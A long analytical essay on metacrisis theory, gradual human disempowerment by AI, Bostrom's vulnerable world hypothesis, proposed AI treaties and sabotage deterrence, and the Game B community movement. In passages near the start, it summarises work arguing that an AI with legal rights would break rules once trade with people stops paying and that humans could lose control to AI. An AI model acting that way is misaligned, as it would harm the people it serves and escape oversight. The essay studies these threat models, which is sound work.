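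If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, governments and companies no longer need people's work. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If it has automated its police and army, it also doesn't have to worry about officers and soldiers refusing orders. Companies and states that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that hand control to AI. Remedies can also cause problems. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people become dependent on a government that doesn't need their work or taxes. All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

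The theory also corrects Schmachtenberger's picture of rivalry. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive partly because they needed taxes and soldiers from their people. Competition between states did terrible damage, but winning required the cooperation of ordinary people, which gave states reason to build schools and extend political rights. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI is dangerous because it would remove the need for that cooperation, and how long the rivalry has existed matters less.

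Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain food or energy because machines outbid them. They also propose measures, including the share of GDP that AI produces, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the share of widely viewed content that people create. Schmachtenberger has proposed no measures this specific for his generator functions. Kulveit and colleagues admit, however, that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

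Other researchers have tried to define the outcome more strictly. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), dependence on AI amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic means of recovering their influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as airline passengers choose where to go without flying the plane. Both papers make it harder to treat all delegation to AI as a step toward catastrophe.

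The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the theory of Kulveit and colleagues includes only feedback that makes matters worse, so people slide toward disaster "without meaningful opposition." He expects political movements, backlash and different choices in different countries, and he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause an upheaval before the technology arrives. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But neither side shows whether resistance or corporate influence would be stronger. Timing also matters, because strikes are effective only while employers still need the workers.

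A more practical disagreement is about law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents called the A-corp, says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that taxes could support those who lose their jobs. Similarly, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread AI to lost jobs to people who cannot afford basic needs, and much of its remedy is to meet those needs at the end of the path.

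*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that legal rights may not be enough, because an AI with property and contract rights will follow the rules only while trade with people is worth more to it than breaking them. As the AI depends less on people, the gains from that trade shrink toward zero. The law could still protect people if someone had the power and the will to enforce it, but that enforcer would have to be aligned with human interests. The argument assumes that the AI acts for itself, so it does not apply to systems that reliably obey people.

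Oil states are the closest existing test of whether governments neglect citizens they do not need. Kulveit and colleagues note that states with large oil revenues can become less accountable because they rely less on taxing their people. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined data from as early as 1800 and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make countries less democratic. Norway already had strong institutions when it found oil, and it remained a democracy and put much of the revenue in a public fund. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power, which looks more like relative disempowerment. All of these states still rely on human officials and soldiers, so they cannot show what would happen if a government needed no one. Still, Norway's example suggests that countries should establish rights and shared ownership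 while governments depend on their citizens.

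## Catastrophe, dystopia and the third attractor

Rights and shared ownership protect people only while they last, and Schmachtenberger doubts that any familiar arrangement of power can both last and keep dangerous technology in check. He expects the present course to end in catastrophe or oppression, so he looks for an alternative to both, the third attractor. Wilberg includes it among five ideas that AI governance research could take from metacrisis theory.

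### A ball and its valleys

The word "attractor" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how something changes over time under a fixed rule. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from anywhere nearby and then does not leave. For example, a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them comes to rest at the bottom of one valley or the other, depending on which side of the ridge it starts. A small push on the ridge decides which valley the ball ends up in, but once the ball has settled at the bottom, it rolls back after a small push.

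A simple equation behaves the same way. If x is the ball's position and changes at the rate x − x³, the attractors are at −1 and 1. A ball placed exactly at 0 stays there, but 0 is not an attractor, because a ball at 0.01 moves toward 1. Placing the ball closer to 0 only delays this. Making 0 a third attractor would require changing the equation so that small departures from 0 shrink. Similarly, a good society that survives only through constant effort is on a ridge. Schmachtenberger wants one in a valley, where any drift toward chaos or tyranny sets off forces that correct it.

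The idea of an attractor loses much of its precision when people apply it to history. Nobody can measure how close a society is to tipping into a different attractor or run its history again, and inventions and laws change the attractors themselves. Human extinction is permanent, but it could come suddenly, since a false alarm could start a nuclear war in a world that had looked stable the day before. Tyrannies have usually ended, so anyone who claims that a future one would be permanent needs to explain why, for example by arguing that AI could replace the soldiers who might refuse orders. The metaphor is useful for asking which social arrangements correct themselves, but it is not evidence that history tends towards either catastrophe or dystopia.

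### The dilemma

*In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (Schmachtenberger, 2022) argues that the two likely outcomes are chaotic breakdown and the oppressive control that people build to prevent it. Its premise is that technology keeps increasing the power to destroy. If that power stays dispersed among competitors, they remain in multipolar traps, and sooner or later one of them causes a catastrophe. An authority strong enough to stop them all must be able to watch and overrule everyone. But then nobody can stop the authority, and the people who most want to control it may be the ones who would abuse it.

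Schmachtenberger applies this to the hope that AI could replace the market by tracking every hidden cost and planning around it (Schmachtenberger and Hagens). Several competing planners would face the same traps that companies face now, and a single planner would be a central point of "failure, capture, and corruption."

The dilemma is much older than AI. Thomas Hobbes, writing after the English Civil War, argued that only an absolute ruler could keep people from fighting each other. John Locke thought this was like avoiding polecats and foxes by letting a lion eat you. England went from civil war to military rule and back to monarchy, but after 1688 it settled on a strong state under Parliament. *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* describes the dilemma as a similar swing, in which the cure for each failure drives society toward the other. This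 fits the metaphor of attractors as valleys badly, because a society that keeps moving between the two dangers has not settled in either valley.

The third attractor must provide enough global coordination to prevent global catastrophes, with checks and balances that stop anyone from capturing it. Schmachtenberger imagines new ways of making collective decisions that would use computers as democracy used the printing press, but there is not yet a design that meets the requirement. He said in 2023 that putting it into practice was "a real, real tricky thing," and in 2025 the Civilization Research Institute still wrote that there was "no known or suggested solution" to the world's predicament. His followers have mostly added ideals. What Is Emerging's *Co-Creating the Third Attractor* (2025) includes an AI-written summary of ten needs, from "Sacred Interdependence" to accountable institutions,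 but does not specify who would inspect laboratories or who could dismiss the inspectors. Plans for new social institutions come mainly from the Game B circle.

We can still use the requirement to judge more limited proposals. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent a year with no central power, and the risk of lasting oppression is 2 percent a year with full central power. In a favorable case, the first half of that power removes three-quarters of the risk of catastrophe and brings only a quarter of the risk of oppression. In an unfavorable case, the two fractions are swapped.

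| Central power | Catastrophe | Oppression | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Half, favorable case | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Half, unfavorable case | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Full | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A limited authority could halve the danger, but it could also be worse than either extreme. An inspectorate would be worse, for example, if determined cheats could evade it but governments could use it to spy on their opponents. Even a 1 percent annual risk is too high to accept for centuries, so Schmachtenberger rejects a compromise and wants institutions that keep reducing the risks of both catastrophe and dystopia.

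### The vulnerable world

Bostrom states the dilemma more carefully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

In his main example, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know that a bomb would take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, the secret would have come out, and a few people would have destroyed cities. Governments that survived would have turned to informers, police raids and constant monitoring.

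Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

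His general solution is much stronger preventive policing combined with global governance. He describes an extreme case of such policing, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

A calculation shows why Bostrom considers anything so drastic. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, a world of 8 billion has 8,000 such people. Policing that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still leave eight destroyed cities. But if only 100,000 people had the necessary skills and equipment, and they were no more murderous than anyone else, the expected number of attackers would be 0.1 even without policing. Restricting access can therefore substitute for total surveillance,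 as long as the dangerous materials are scarce. Bostrom recommends starting with such partial measures, for example by letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine.

He also shows that "concentrated power" can mean power over citizens, which is needed to stop a lone attacker, or power over states, which is needed to stop those that would gain by attacking first. More surveillance at home might even make wars between states worse. Some dangers, such as a cheap and deadly engineered virus, would require both kinds of power.

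Bostrom deliberately says little about the drawbacks. He concedes that a surveillance system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use it. Schmachtenberger treats oppression as a second catastrophe to avoid, whereas Bostrom thinks the risk of it might be worth accepting. A weakness of Bostrom's solution is that a world authority might prevent attacks by individuals but become capable of worse ones itself, since governments built the nuclear arsenals and the largest biological weapons programs.

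### The corridor and the path

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson studied the same problem within countries in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). People live with violence or rigid custom where the state is too weak, and under despotism where it is too strong. Liberty survives in a corridor between the two, where state and society are about equally strong. To stay in the corridor, both have to keep growing stronger, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place.

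In a mathematical version of the theory, rulers and citizens each invest in their own power. Depending on the starting balance, a country ends up with a weak state, a despotic state or an inclusive one. When the two sides are closely matched, each has the most reason to keep up with the other, so the inclusive state becomes the most capable of the three. This result is the best theoretical support for a third attractor, because the good outcome is stable and a small disturbance would not push a country out of it. The model also contradicts the simple form of the dilemma, in which a state must lose its checks to gain the power to act.

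The theory is harder to apply to the whole world, which has no organized public comparable to a nation's. A world government would also have no foreign rivals to fear, and its subjects would have no other country to escape to. National governments could, however, check an international agency as a society checks its state, by withholding money, staff and access to their laboratories.

Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, brought the dilemma to a wide audience in a TED talk. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025) describes two ways to distribute the power of AI. "Let It Rip" gives it to everyone and probably leads to chaos, through fraud, hacking and biological weapons. "Lock It Down" gives it to a few companies or states and probably leads to dystopia. Harris wants a narrow path between them on which power is "matched with responsibility at every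 level." In a conversation with Hagens, Harris (2026) again named misuse, concentrated power and ubiquitous surveillance as dangers to avoid at the same time.

His first steps include product liability, protection for whistleblowers and limits on manipulative AI companions for children. These measures could restrain companies but would hardly affect a secret military project. His main hope is common knowledge. He argues that once everyone knows that everyone else considers the present course insane, the rational choice is to look for another one together. That would be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing would still be each side's best choice.

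Harris also cites past examples of restraint, some stronger than others. Governments did sign and monitor limits on nuclear tests. But Harris overstates the case when he says that the United States and China coordinated to prevent the editing of human embryos' genes. China imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist who in 2018 announced the first gene-edited babies, but the two countries have no treaty on embryo editing.

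### Three proposals for controlling AI

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took. Members would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40 percent efficiency, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit. Inspectors would have to visit many companies and universities, but not watch people at home. This would at first be a modest third way, though it would give two governments great influence over everyone else.

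The power needed to enforce the draft treaty's computing limit might not stay modest. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 5.5 × 10²³ in five years, which is below the limit. The treaty therefore also bans research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the limits harder to verify. Enforcing that ban would mean monitoring researchers and their ideas, which requires far more intrusive power than counting chips.

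The Civilization Research Institute similarly complains that Cold War agreements moved the competition from the number of warheads to the systems that deliver them. This is partly true, since the first US–Soviet arms agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers and both sides then put more warheads on each missile. Later treaties limited the warheads too, so negotiators can sometimes restrict the new form of competition as well.

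Proposals for an international AI agency vary widely in how much power it would have. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material but depends on states to punish violations. The incident channel and dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 are weaker still. At the other extreme, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that only a single multinational organization be allowed to develop advanced AI. That would end the race between its members, but whoever captured the organization would control the most powerful AI in the world.

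Rivals have refused to accept such a monopoly before. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity and no state could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working.

The history of chemical weapons is more encouraging. The agency that enforces the ban on them can inspect factories but has no army. In 2002 the United States pressed the other members into removing its director, José Bustani, and an international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful. So even a weak agency can be captured. But this one had little power to abuse, and by 2023 it had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared. It was also too weak to stop Syria from hiding some of its stock.

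In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system with no central authority. They argue that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will spy on the project, then disrupt it with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think fear of sabotage already restrains such attempts. They also want states to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, which means close control over everyone except the leading powers.

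In the two-lab example, with the loss from a disaster set at 500, a lab gets 60 by racing against a careful rival and 40 if both are careful. Sabotage that reduced the racer's payoff to zero would therefore deter racing only if its chance of success were above one in three. The threat must also be believable, even though carrying it out might start a war. A training run crosses no obvious line at which a rival would have to act, unlike the visible attack that would trigger nuclear retaliation.

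Past sabotage of nuclear programs has had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer virus destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and built more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a secret weapons program that, according to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, had not existed before. Sabotage may delay a program but also drive it into hiding, where inspectors would have more trouble finding it. The threat of sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for a treaty, though it could support one by making cheating less attractive.

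### Whether there are only two bad outcomes

Schmachtenberger's two outcomes, catastrophe and dystopia, do not cover everything that could go wrong. Dictatorships can also race each other. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely and still built a huge secret biological weapons program, so a world of surveillance states could be both oppressive and end in catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment would be a different failure, with neither a breakdown nor a tyrant.

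Power over states can also grow without power over citizens. The inspections under the 1987 missile treaty did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to spy more on its own people. An authority may be very strong on one subject and have no power over others. Bostrom says his argument supports only the ability to prevent the gravest dangers, and that states could remain free to disagree about almost everything else.

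The world has also survived for more than eighty years with nuclear weapons and without a world government. This is a reason to doubt the highest estimates of the danger, but it cannot show that the present arrangement is safe. If the risk of catastrophe had been 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through eighty years would still have been about 45 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would have been less than 2 percent.

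Schmachtenberger's defenders can reply that every new dangerous technology would need its own inspectors, until many narrow powers added up to a broad one. Whether that happens will depend largely on how cheap the technologies become. As long as advanced AI needs rare chips and large buildings, separate agencies under different governments could control it without watching everyone. If anyone could train a dangerous system on a home computer, the world would resemble the scenario Bostrom imagines in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, and limited inspections would not be enough.

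## Game B and the redesign of civilization

Inspections restrain people who would otherwise gain from building something dangerous. A more ambitious strategy is to change society so that fewer people would gain from it. This is the aim of Game B, a proposed cooperative successor to the present competitive order, which its advocates call Game A. The names come from a group around Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall. Rutt ran technology companies and later chaired the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Schmachtenberger explained his theory on Rutt's podcast. Hall, another technology entrepreneur, was a trustee of the institute and became a close colleague of Schmachtenberger.

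### What the two games are

In *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, an episode of the Denizen podcast, Hall describes Game A as a way of organizing more people than can know each other personally. Foragers lived in small bands. Agricultural societies replaced personal ties with hierarchies and formal rules, which let them organize far more people and absorb the bands around them. They then entered arms races with each other, which Hall believes must end in collapse. According to a summary by Life Itself, Rutt dated the start of Game A much later, to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. The date affects the remedy, because stronger international institutions might repair a fault in the system of sovereign states, but a fault in large societies as such would extend to nearly all of modern life.

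Game B is harder to define. In a 2019 conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Hall deliberately gave several definitions so that listeners might notice what they had in common. One is learning to deal with complex things, such as forests and communities, without forcing them into complicated systems of fixed parts and procedures. Another is a way for strangers to collaborate without anyone directing them. *Howdy on the Other Side*, Rowson's (2026) tribute to Rutt, quotes a further definition from the movement's wiki, which describes Game B as any cooperative system that can outcompete exploitative ones "through manifest appeal and willful, voluntary participation." Under this definition, a fair and kind community that collapsed would never have been Game B, so no failure could count against the idea. A better definition would require only cooperation and treat outcompeting exploitative systems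 as a prediction.

### From a political party to spores

In 2012 Rutt wrote a 64-page paper on what was wrong with society and sent it first to Hall. That September, eight or nine people met in Staunton, Virginia, and decided to found a political party. The Emancipation Party appeared before the end of the year, with a program that included a basic income and a new monetary system. The group first used "Game B" as the name for a path that would lead people into the party. Over about nine months and five meetings, most members came to believe that a list of reforms was too narrow, and Game B became the main project.

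The group then broke up. One camp wanted to redesign institutions, while the other wanted people to work on themselves first, through practices such as meditation, therapy and psychedelics. Rutt leaned toward institutions and Hall stood somewhere between the camps. Both now say the two kinds of change depend on each other. Rutt told Denizen that the group had at most about a hundred members, all of them well-meaning, and had never discussed how to govern itself. He ended the group by telling everyone to go into "spore mode," like a fern whose spores can lie in the ground for decades before they sprout. This is only one small case, but it shows that a group can break up even when its members mean well and are not competing for land or profit.

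From 2013 to 2018, Hall, Schmachtenberger and the philosopher Forrest Landry developed the theory in San Diego. Around 2018 the name spread online without any plan, and a nearly dormant Facebook group that Rutt had set up in 2014 grew to several thousand members, with about twenty subgroups on subjects such as parenting and education. According to Clearer Thinking, Rutt was executive producer of a film, *An Initiation to Game~B*. He died on May 27, 2026. In a comment on Rowson's tribute, a friend wrote that Rutt had been working on a series of essays meant to clarify Game B. The friend hoped Rutt's family would publish what he had finished.

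### Communities with membranes

Rutt placed his hopes in communities he called Proto-Bs, which would practice a transitional form of Game B while still depending on the ordinary economy. Each would have roughly 150 members, or at most about 1,500. The lower figure comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who argued that people can keep track of only about 150 relationships. In a group of that size, someone who steals soon becomes known for it.

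The exact number is doubtful. Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues (2021) repeated Dunbar's calculation of human group size from the brains of other primates, and one version gave a plausible range of 4 to 520. The argument about reputation still holds, because it requires only that members know each other's conduct.

Each community would have a "membrane," meaning rules about which people, goods and messages may enter or leave. A simple model shows how this could protect cooperation. Suppose that in every dealing between two people, a cooperator gives up 1 unit to provide the other person with 3, while a cheat gives nothing. If people meet at random, cheats end up 1 unit ahead, because they receive as much help as cooperators and give none. Now suppose that a fraction r of everyone's dealings are with people of their own type and the rest are random. Cooperators then receive 3r more units than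 cheats, so they do better overall if r is above one third. A membrane can therefore let in a fair number of cheats and still work. But it only keeps out people who want to join or trade, and does not stop a neighbor from taking the harvest by force.

Rutt wanted the communities to differ. Some might share all income, some part of it and some none, and members could move to the arrangements that worked best. All the communities would have a duty to treat each other as peers, and would follow agreed protocols for trade and migration. His model was the internet, where very different networks can exchange data because they all follow one simple protocol. A single community could run a clinic and buy hospital care outside, and several could pool their money for insurance. Rutt hoped the successful communities would, over time, link up into an economy of their own.

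### Schmachtenberger's design criteria

Schmachtenberger starts from the requirements for a viable civilization instead of from settlements, and Civilization Emerging derives these requirements from his two generator functions. Such a civilization must make cooperation more rewarding than rivalry, reuse its materials so that nothing runs out or piles up, and keep its built systems in harmony with the living systems they depend on. It must also function without continued growth.

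In his conversation with Rutt, Schmachtenberger contrasts rivalrous relations with non-rivalrous ones, in which my gain doesn't affect you, and anti-rivalrous ones, in which my gain is also yours. He thinks a viable civilization needs anti-rivalrous relations, and he knows of no way to achieve them while private property exists. He proposes shared access instead. Supermarket shoppers don't need to own carts because the shop keeps enough for its busiest hour. He thinks shared cars could work the same way, with about a twentieth as many vehicles.

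A 2015 International Transport Forum simulation of travel in Lisbon supports the direction of this example. It found that about a tenth of the cars would be enough if people shared rides and the metro kept running. But sharing works less well for things whose supply can't be increased. Two families can't each have the same seaside house to themselves for August, whoever owns it, so somebody must decide who goes.

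Private property can also meet Schmachtenberger's criteria. Christopher Costello and colleagues (2008) compared more than 11,000 fisheries and found that those whose fishers owned tradable shares of the catch were about half as likely to have collapsed. A fisher who owns a share gains when the fish recover, so this form of property aligns the interests that Schmachtenberger wants to align. A government or another common authority still has to set the overall limit on the catch.

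The world economy is far from closing its material loops. Willi Haas and colleagues (2015) calculated that it recycled only about 6 percent of the materials it processed in 2005. About 44 percent provided energy, mostly as fuel, food and animal feed, and much of the rest went into buildings and other lasting structures. Better recycling alone would therefore not close the loops, because people would also have to replace fossil fuels and stop adding to the total stock of roads and buildings.

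### Whether repair is impossible

Rutt was not certain that change on this scale was necessary. In Rutt and Schmachtenberger, he played the skeptic and described his proposal to repair liberal democracy instead. He said that keeping money out of politics might take a constitutional amendment, and that a dozen or so powerful economic rules could replace many detailed ones. His examples were a carbon tax that starts at $50 a ton and rises by $10 a year to $200, and a 200 percent tax on advertising.

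Schmachtenberger called the repair formally impossible, partly because he thinks economic power is more fundamental than law. Candidates need money and allies, so those who would lose from a reform support its opponents, often through think tanks and offshore accounts that voters cannot trace. Large companies can threaten to move abroad. The people who would have to pass campaign finance reform owe their seats to the present system. Rutt added the economist Mancur Olson's point that a small group with much at stake usually organizes better than a large public in which each person has little to lose.

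This is a serious obstacle, but politicians have overcome it. Nineteenth-century British candidates spent ruinous sums on elections, including bribes, because their rivals did. In 1883 Parliament capped their spending. Between the elections of 1880 and 1885, declared spending fell by about 40 percent, although the electorate nearly doubled. Many members of Parliament had a reason to end the spending race because they were paying for it too.

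Schmachtenberger also argued that national laws leave countries trapped in competition with each other. Rutt suggested a tariff on imports from countries without a carbon tax. Schmachtenberger expected countries such as Brazil to keep buying cheap, untaxed Chinese goods and gain an economic advantage, until voters in the taxing country demanded repeal. The record is mixed. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement, and in December 2024 Brazil passed a law to create its own carbon market. But Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014 and Canada scrapped its consumer carbon charge in 2025, both under the kind of public pressure Schmachtenberger described.

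His best reason is that force cannot stop some states and people. The United Nations cannot disarm a state that has nuclear weapons, and police could not arrest someone who had arranged for an engineered pathogen to spread if he died. Pricing harms would not solve this problem, and a network of cooperative communities would not solve it easily. Schmachtenberger hopes that in close communities, where people look after each other, neighbors would notice a troubled person early, without a surveillance state. Rutt replied that every society has sociopaths, perhaps 0.5 to 2 percent of its people, and that any design needs a defense against them. At 1 percent, nearly four in five communities of 150 people would have at least one.

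Schmachtenberger describes tendencies and does not prove a formal impossibility. One successful repair is enough to show that a tendency is not a law. A proof of impossibility states its assumptions exactly and shows that nothing can satisfy them all, as the economist Kenneth Arrow did for voting rules in 1951. Schmachtenberger is similarly loose when he says that inventing a technology is a problem of polynomial difficulty, whereas checking it for long-term harm is NP-hard. NP-hard problems are ones for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as they grow larger. To apply the term to safety, he would have to define the safety problem precisely, which he does not attempt.

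His informal point is sound, since inventing something is much easier than foreseeing its effects. Rutt agreed, but observed that taken literally, it would mean people could never do anything. It would also be a stronger objection to a new civilization than to a carbon tax, which would have far fewer effects to foresee.

### How cooperation could win

Rutt's main worry was that nobody had found a believable way from Game A to Game B. The theory itself creates this difficulty, because it implies that a community that refuses to exploit anyone should lose to those that do, just as people who refuse the plough lose to neighbors who adopt it. Schmachtenberger raises the problem himself, citing Tibet, which could not resist China.

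He answers that honest cooperation is an advantage nobody can turn into a weapon. In ordinary companies and states, people hide information from colleagues and mislead rivals. He imagines a society where nobody gains by this, because everyone's well-being depends on shared resources and transparent accounts. Such a society would understand the world better and solve more problems. Instead of building an army, it would protect itself by selling potential enemies solutions they need. It would also give away its methods, and anyone who copied them would become cooperative too. A relatively small number of people could start it, and others would follow when they saw that life there was better.

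Some of this is plausible. Between 1949 and 1961, roughly 3 million people left East Germany for the West, so one social order can draw people away from another by being more attractive. But East Germany then built the Berlin Wall, and West Germany had an army and allies to protect it.

The claim that nobody can turn cooperation into a weapon is doubtful, because rivals can copy one part of it. The US Army holds after-action reviews, in which soldiers of every rank are supposed to say frankly what went wrong. The practice depends on honesty within the group, and the army uses it to fight better. Schmachtenberger could reply that the army has adopted only a fragment of Game B, but a ruthless state would choose the same fragment.

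Posing no threat also gives a society little protection. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a long-standing law against killing. When Māori invaders arrived in 1835, the Moriori met in council and decided not to fight. The invaders killed about a sixth of them and enslaved the rest. The Moriori had no advanced inventions to sell, so their case tests only part of Schmachtenberger's plan. But a rich and unarmed society might be an even more tempting target.

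Growth by attraction also takes time. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that Christianity grew by about 40 percent a decade in its first three centuries, mostly without state support. A movement that grew at that rate from 1,000 people would need about 336 years to reach 80 million, or 1 percent of the world's present population. At 40 percent a year, it would need about 34 years. Methods can spread faster than settlements because people can copy them without moving. But Hall told Denizen that his estimate of the time left kept shrinking between 2013 and 2018, and he compared the group's task to building lifeboats. AI companies would remain free to race until Game B was large enough to affect governments.

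### Communities that have tried

No Proto-B seems to have published results, so the best evidence comes from older communities. Richard Sosis (2000) studied 200 communes founded in the United States in the nineteenth century. Twenty years after founding, 39 percent of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6 percent of the secular ones. In a smaller sample, Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) found that religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more sacrifices, such as giving up alcohol or certain clothes. Sacrifices did not help the secular communes in the same way. These findings are discouraging for Game B, which is mostly secular, although its supporters hope to give people a shared sense of meaning.

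RadicalxChange's *Secret Societies, Network States, Burning Man, Zuzalu, and More* says that communities based on shared beliefs often fail by becoming dogmatic and autocratic or by falling apart in discord. The original Game B group fell apart in discord.

The Hutterites, a Christian group that began in the sixteenth century, closely resemble Rutt's design. They own property in common and live in colonies that follow similar rules and usually divide at around 150 people. About 400 colony members settled in the Dakotas in the 1870s, and there are now around 50,000 Hutterites in the United States and Canada. Small linked communities can therefore last for centuries inside a competitive economy. But the Hutterites have grown by having many children, and they attract few converts. They are also pacifists, and in 1918 two of their young men died after mistreatment in American military prisons.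 Most of the colonies then moved to Canada, and they survived because Canada let them in.

Israel's kibbutzim are a test of whether secular communities can attract and keep people. At their height in the 1940s, these farming communities held about 7 percent of the Jewish population of Palestine, and well over 100,000 people live in them today. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that better-educated and more skilled members were more likely to leave, because they could earn more elsewhere. Most kibbutzim gave up equal pay after a debt crisis in the 1980s. Game B, by contrast, needs the most capable people to move in. A community can lose fewer of these people by offering things a salary can't buy, but it has to keep offering them.

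### Taiwan

Schmachtenberger's criteria also apply to how people make decisions. In an interview with Future Thinkers, he criticizes majority voting because it begins with a finished proposal. For example, a town might vote on a bridge that would shorten the drive to work but kill the local owls. One side must lose, and over time the two sides become enemies. He would first ask everyone what they care about and then look for a plan that serves them all. The town might build the bridge somewhere else, or a company whose staff make most of the crossings might move its office.

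Taiwan has tried something similar. In 2014 students occupied its parliament to protest a trade agreement with China, and volunteer programmers who had supported them then worked with the government on a consultation process called vTaiwan. It used Polis, a program in which people vote on short statements and add their own but cannot reply to each other, which limits quarrels. The software groups participants by how they vote and highlights statements that appeal to every group. In 2015 supporters and opponents of Uber agreed on several points, including insurance and fair treatment of taxi drivers, and the government used them in new rules. By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and about 80 percent of them had led to some government action.

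The process never bound the government, however, and ministries made little use of it after 2018. Under a newer approach, about 450 citizens drawn from a random sample of the public met online in March 2024 to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate famous people. They wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for losses, and parliament passed a law along those lines in July.

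These results support Schmachtenberger's belief that people can find solutions that a yes-or-no vote would hide. But Taiwan achieved them with elections, political parties and a market economy, so they are better evidence for repairing democracy, as Rutt proposes, than for replacing it. Hostility between the parties also continued. In 2025 campaigners tried to remove 31 opposition legislators in recall votes, and all the attempts failed.

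Taiwan also resembles the society Schmachtenberger imagines in that other countries need what it makes. It produces most of the world's advanced computer chips, and many Taiwanese hope that other countries will protect it for that reason. This may help, but Taiwan's government also maintains an army, buys American weapons and in 2024 extended compulsory military service from four months to a year.

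### Blueprints and experiments

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper compared two ways of changing society. Utopian engineers work toward a plan for the whole society. Piecemeal engineers look for the worst present evils and change one institution at a time, for example by introducing health insurance. Popper preferred the piecemeal method because people can agree on an evil such as hunger more easily than on an ideal. They can also learn from a limited change, but when everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. He feared that utopian planners would silence critics, since complaints slow the plan.

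The political scientist James C. Scott supported this argument with historical cases in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). One of them resembles Game B. From 1967 Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, encouraged farmers to move into cooperative villages, which he hoped would revive African traditions of sharing. Few moved, and in 1973 he made it compulsory. Officials relocated at least 5 million people within about three years, often to places chosen for their roads rather than their soil, and food production fell. Scott blamed the combination of the planners' contempt for local practical knowledge, a state strong enough to impose the plan, and a public too weak to resist it.

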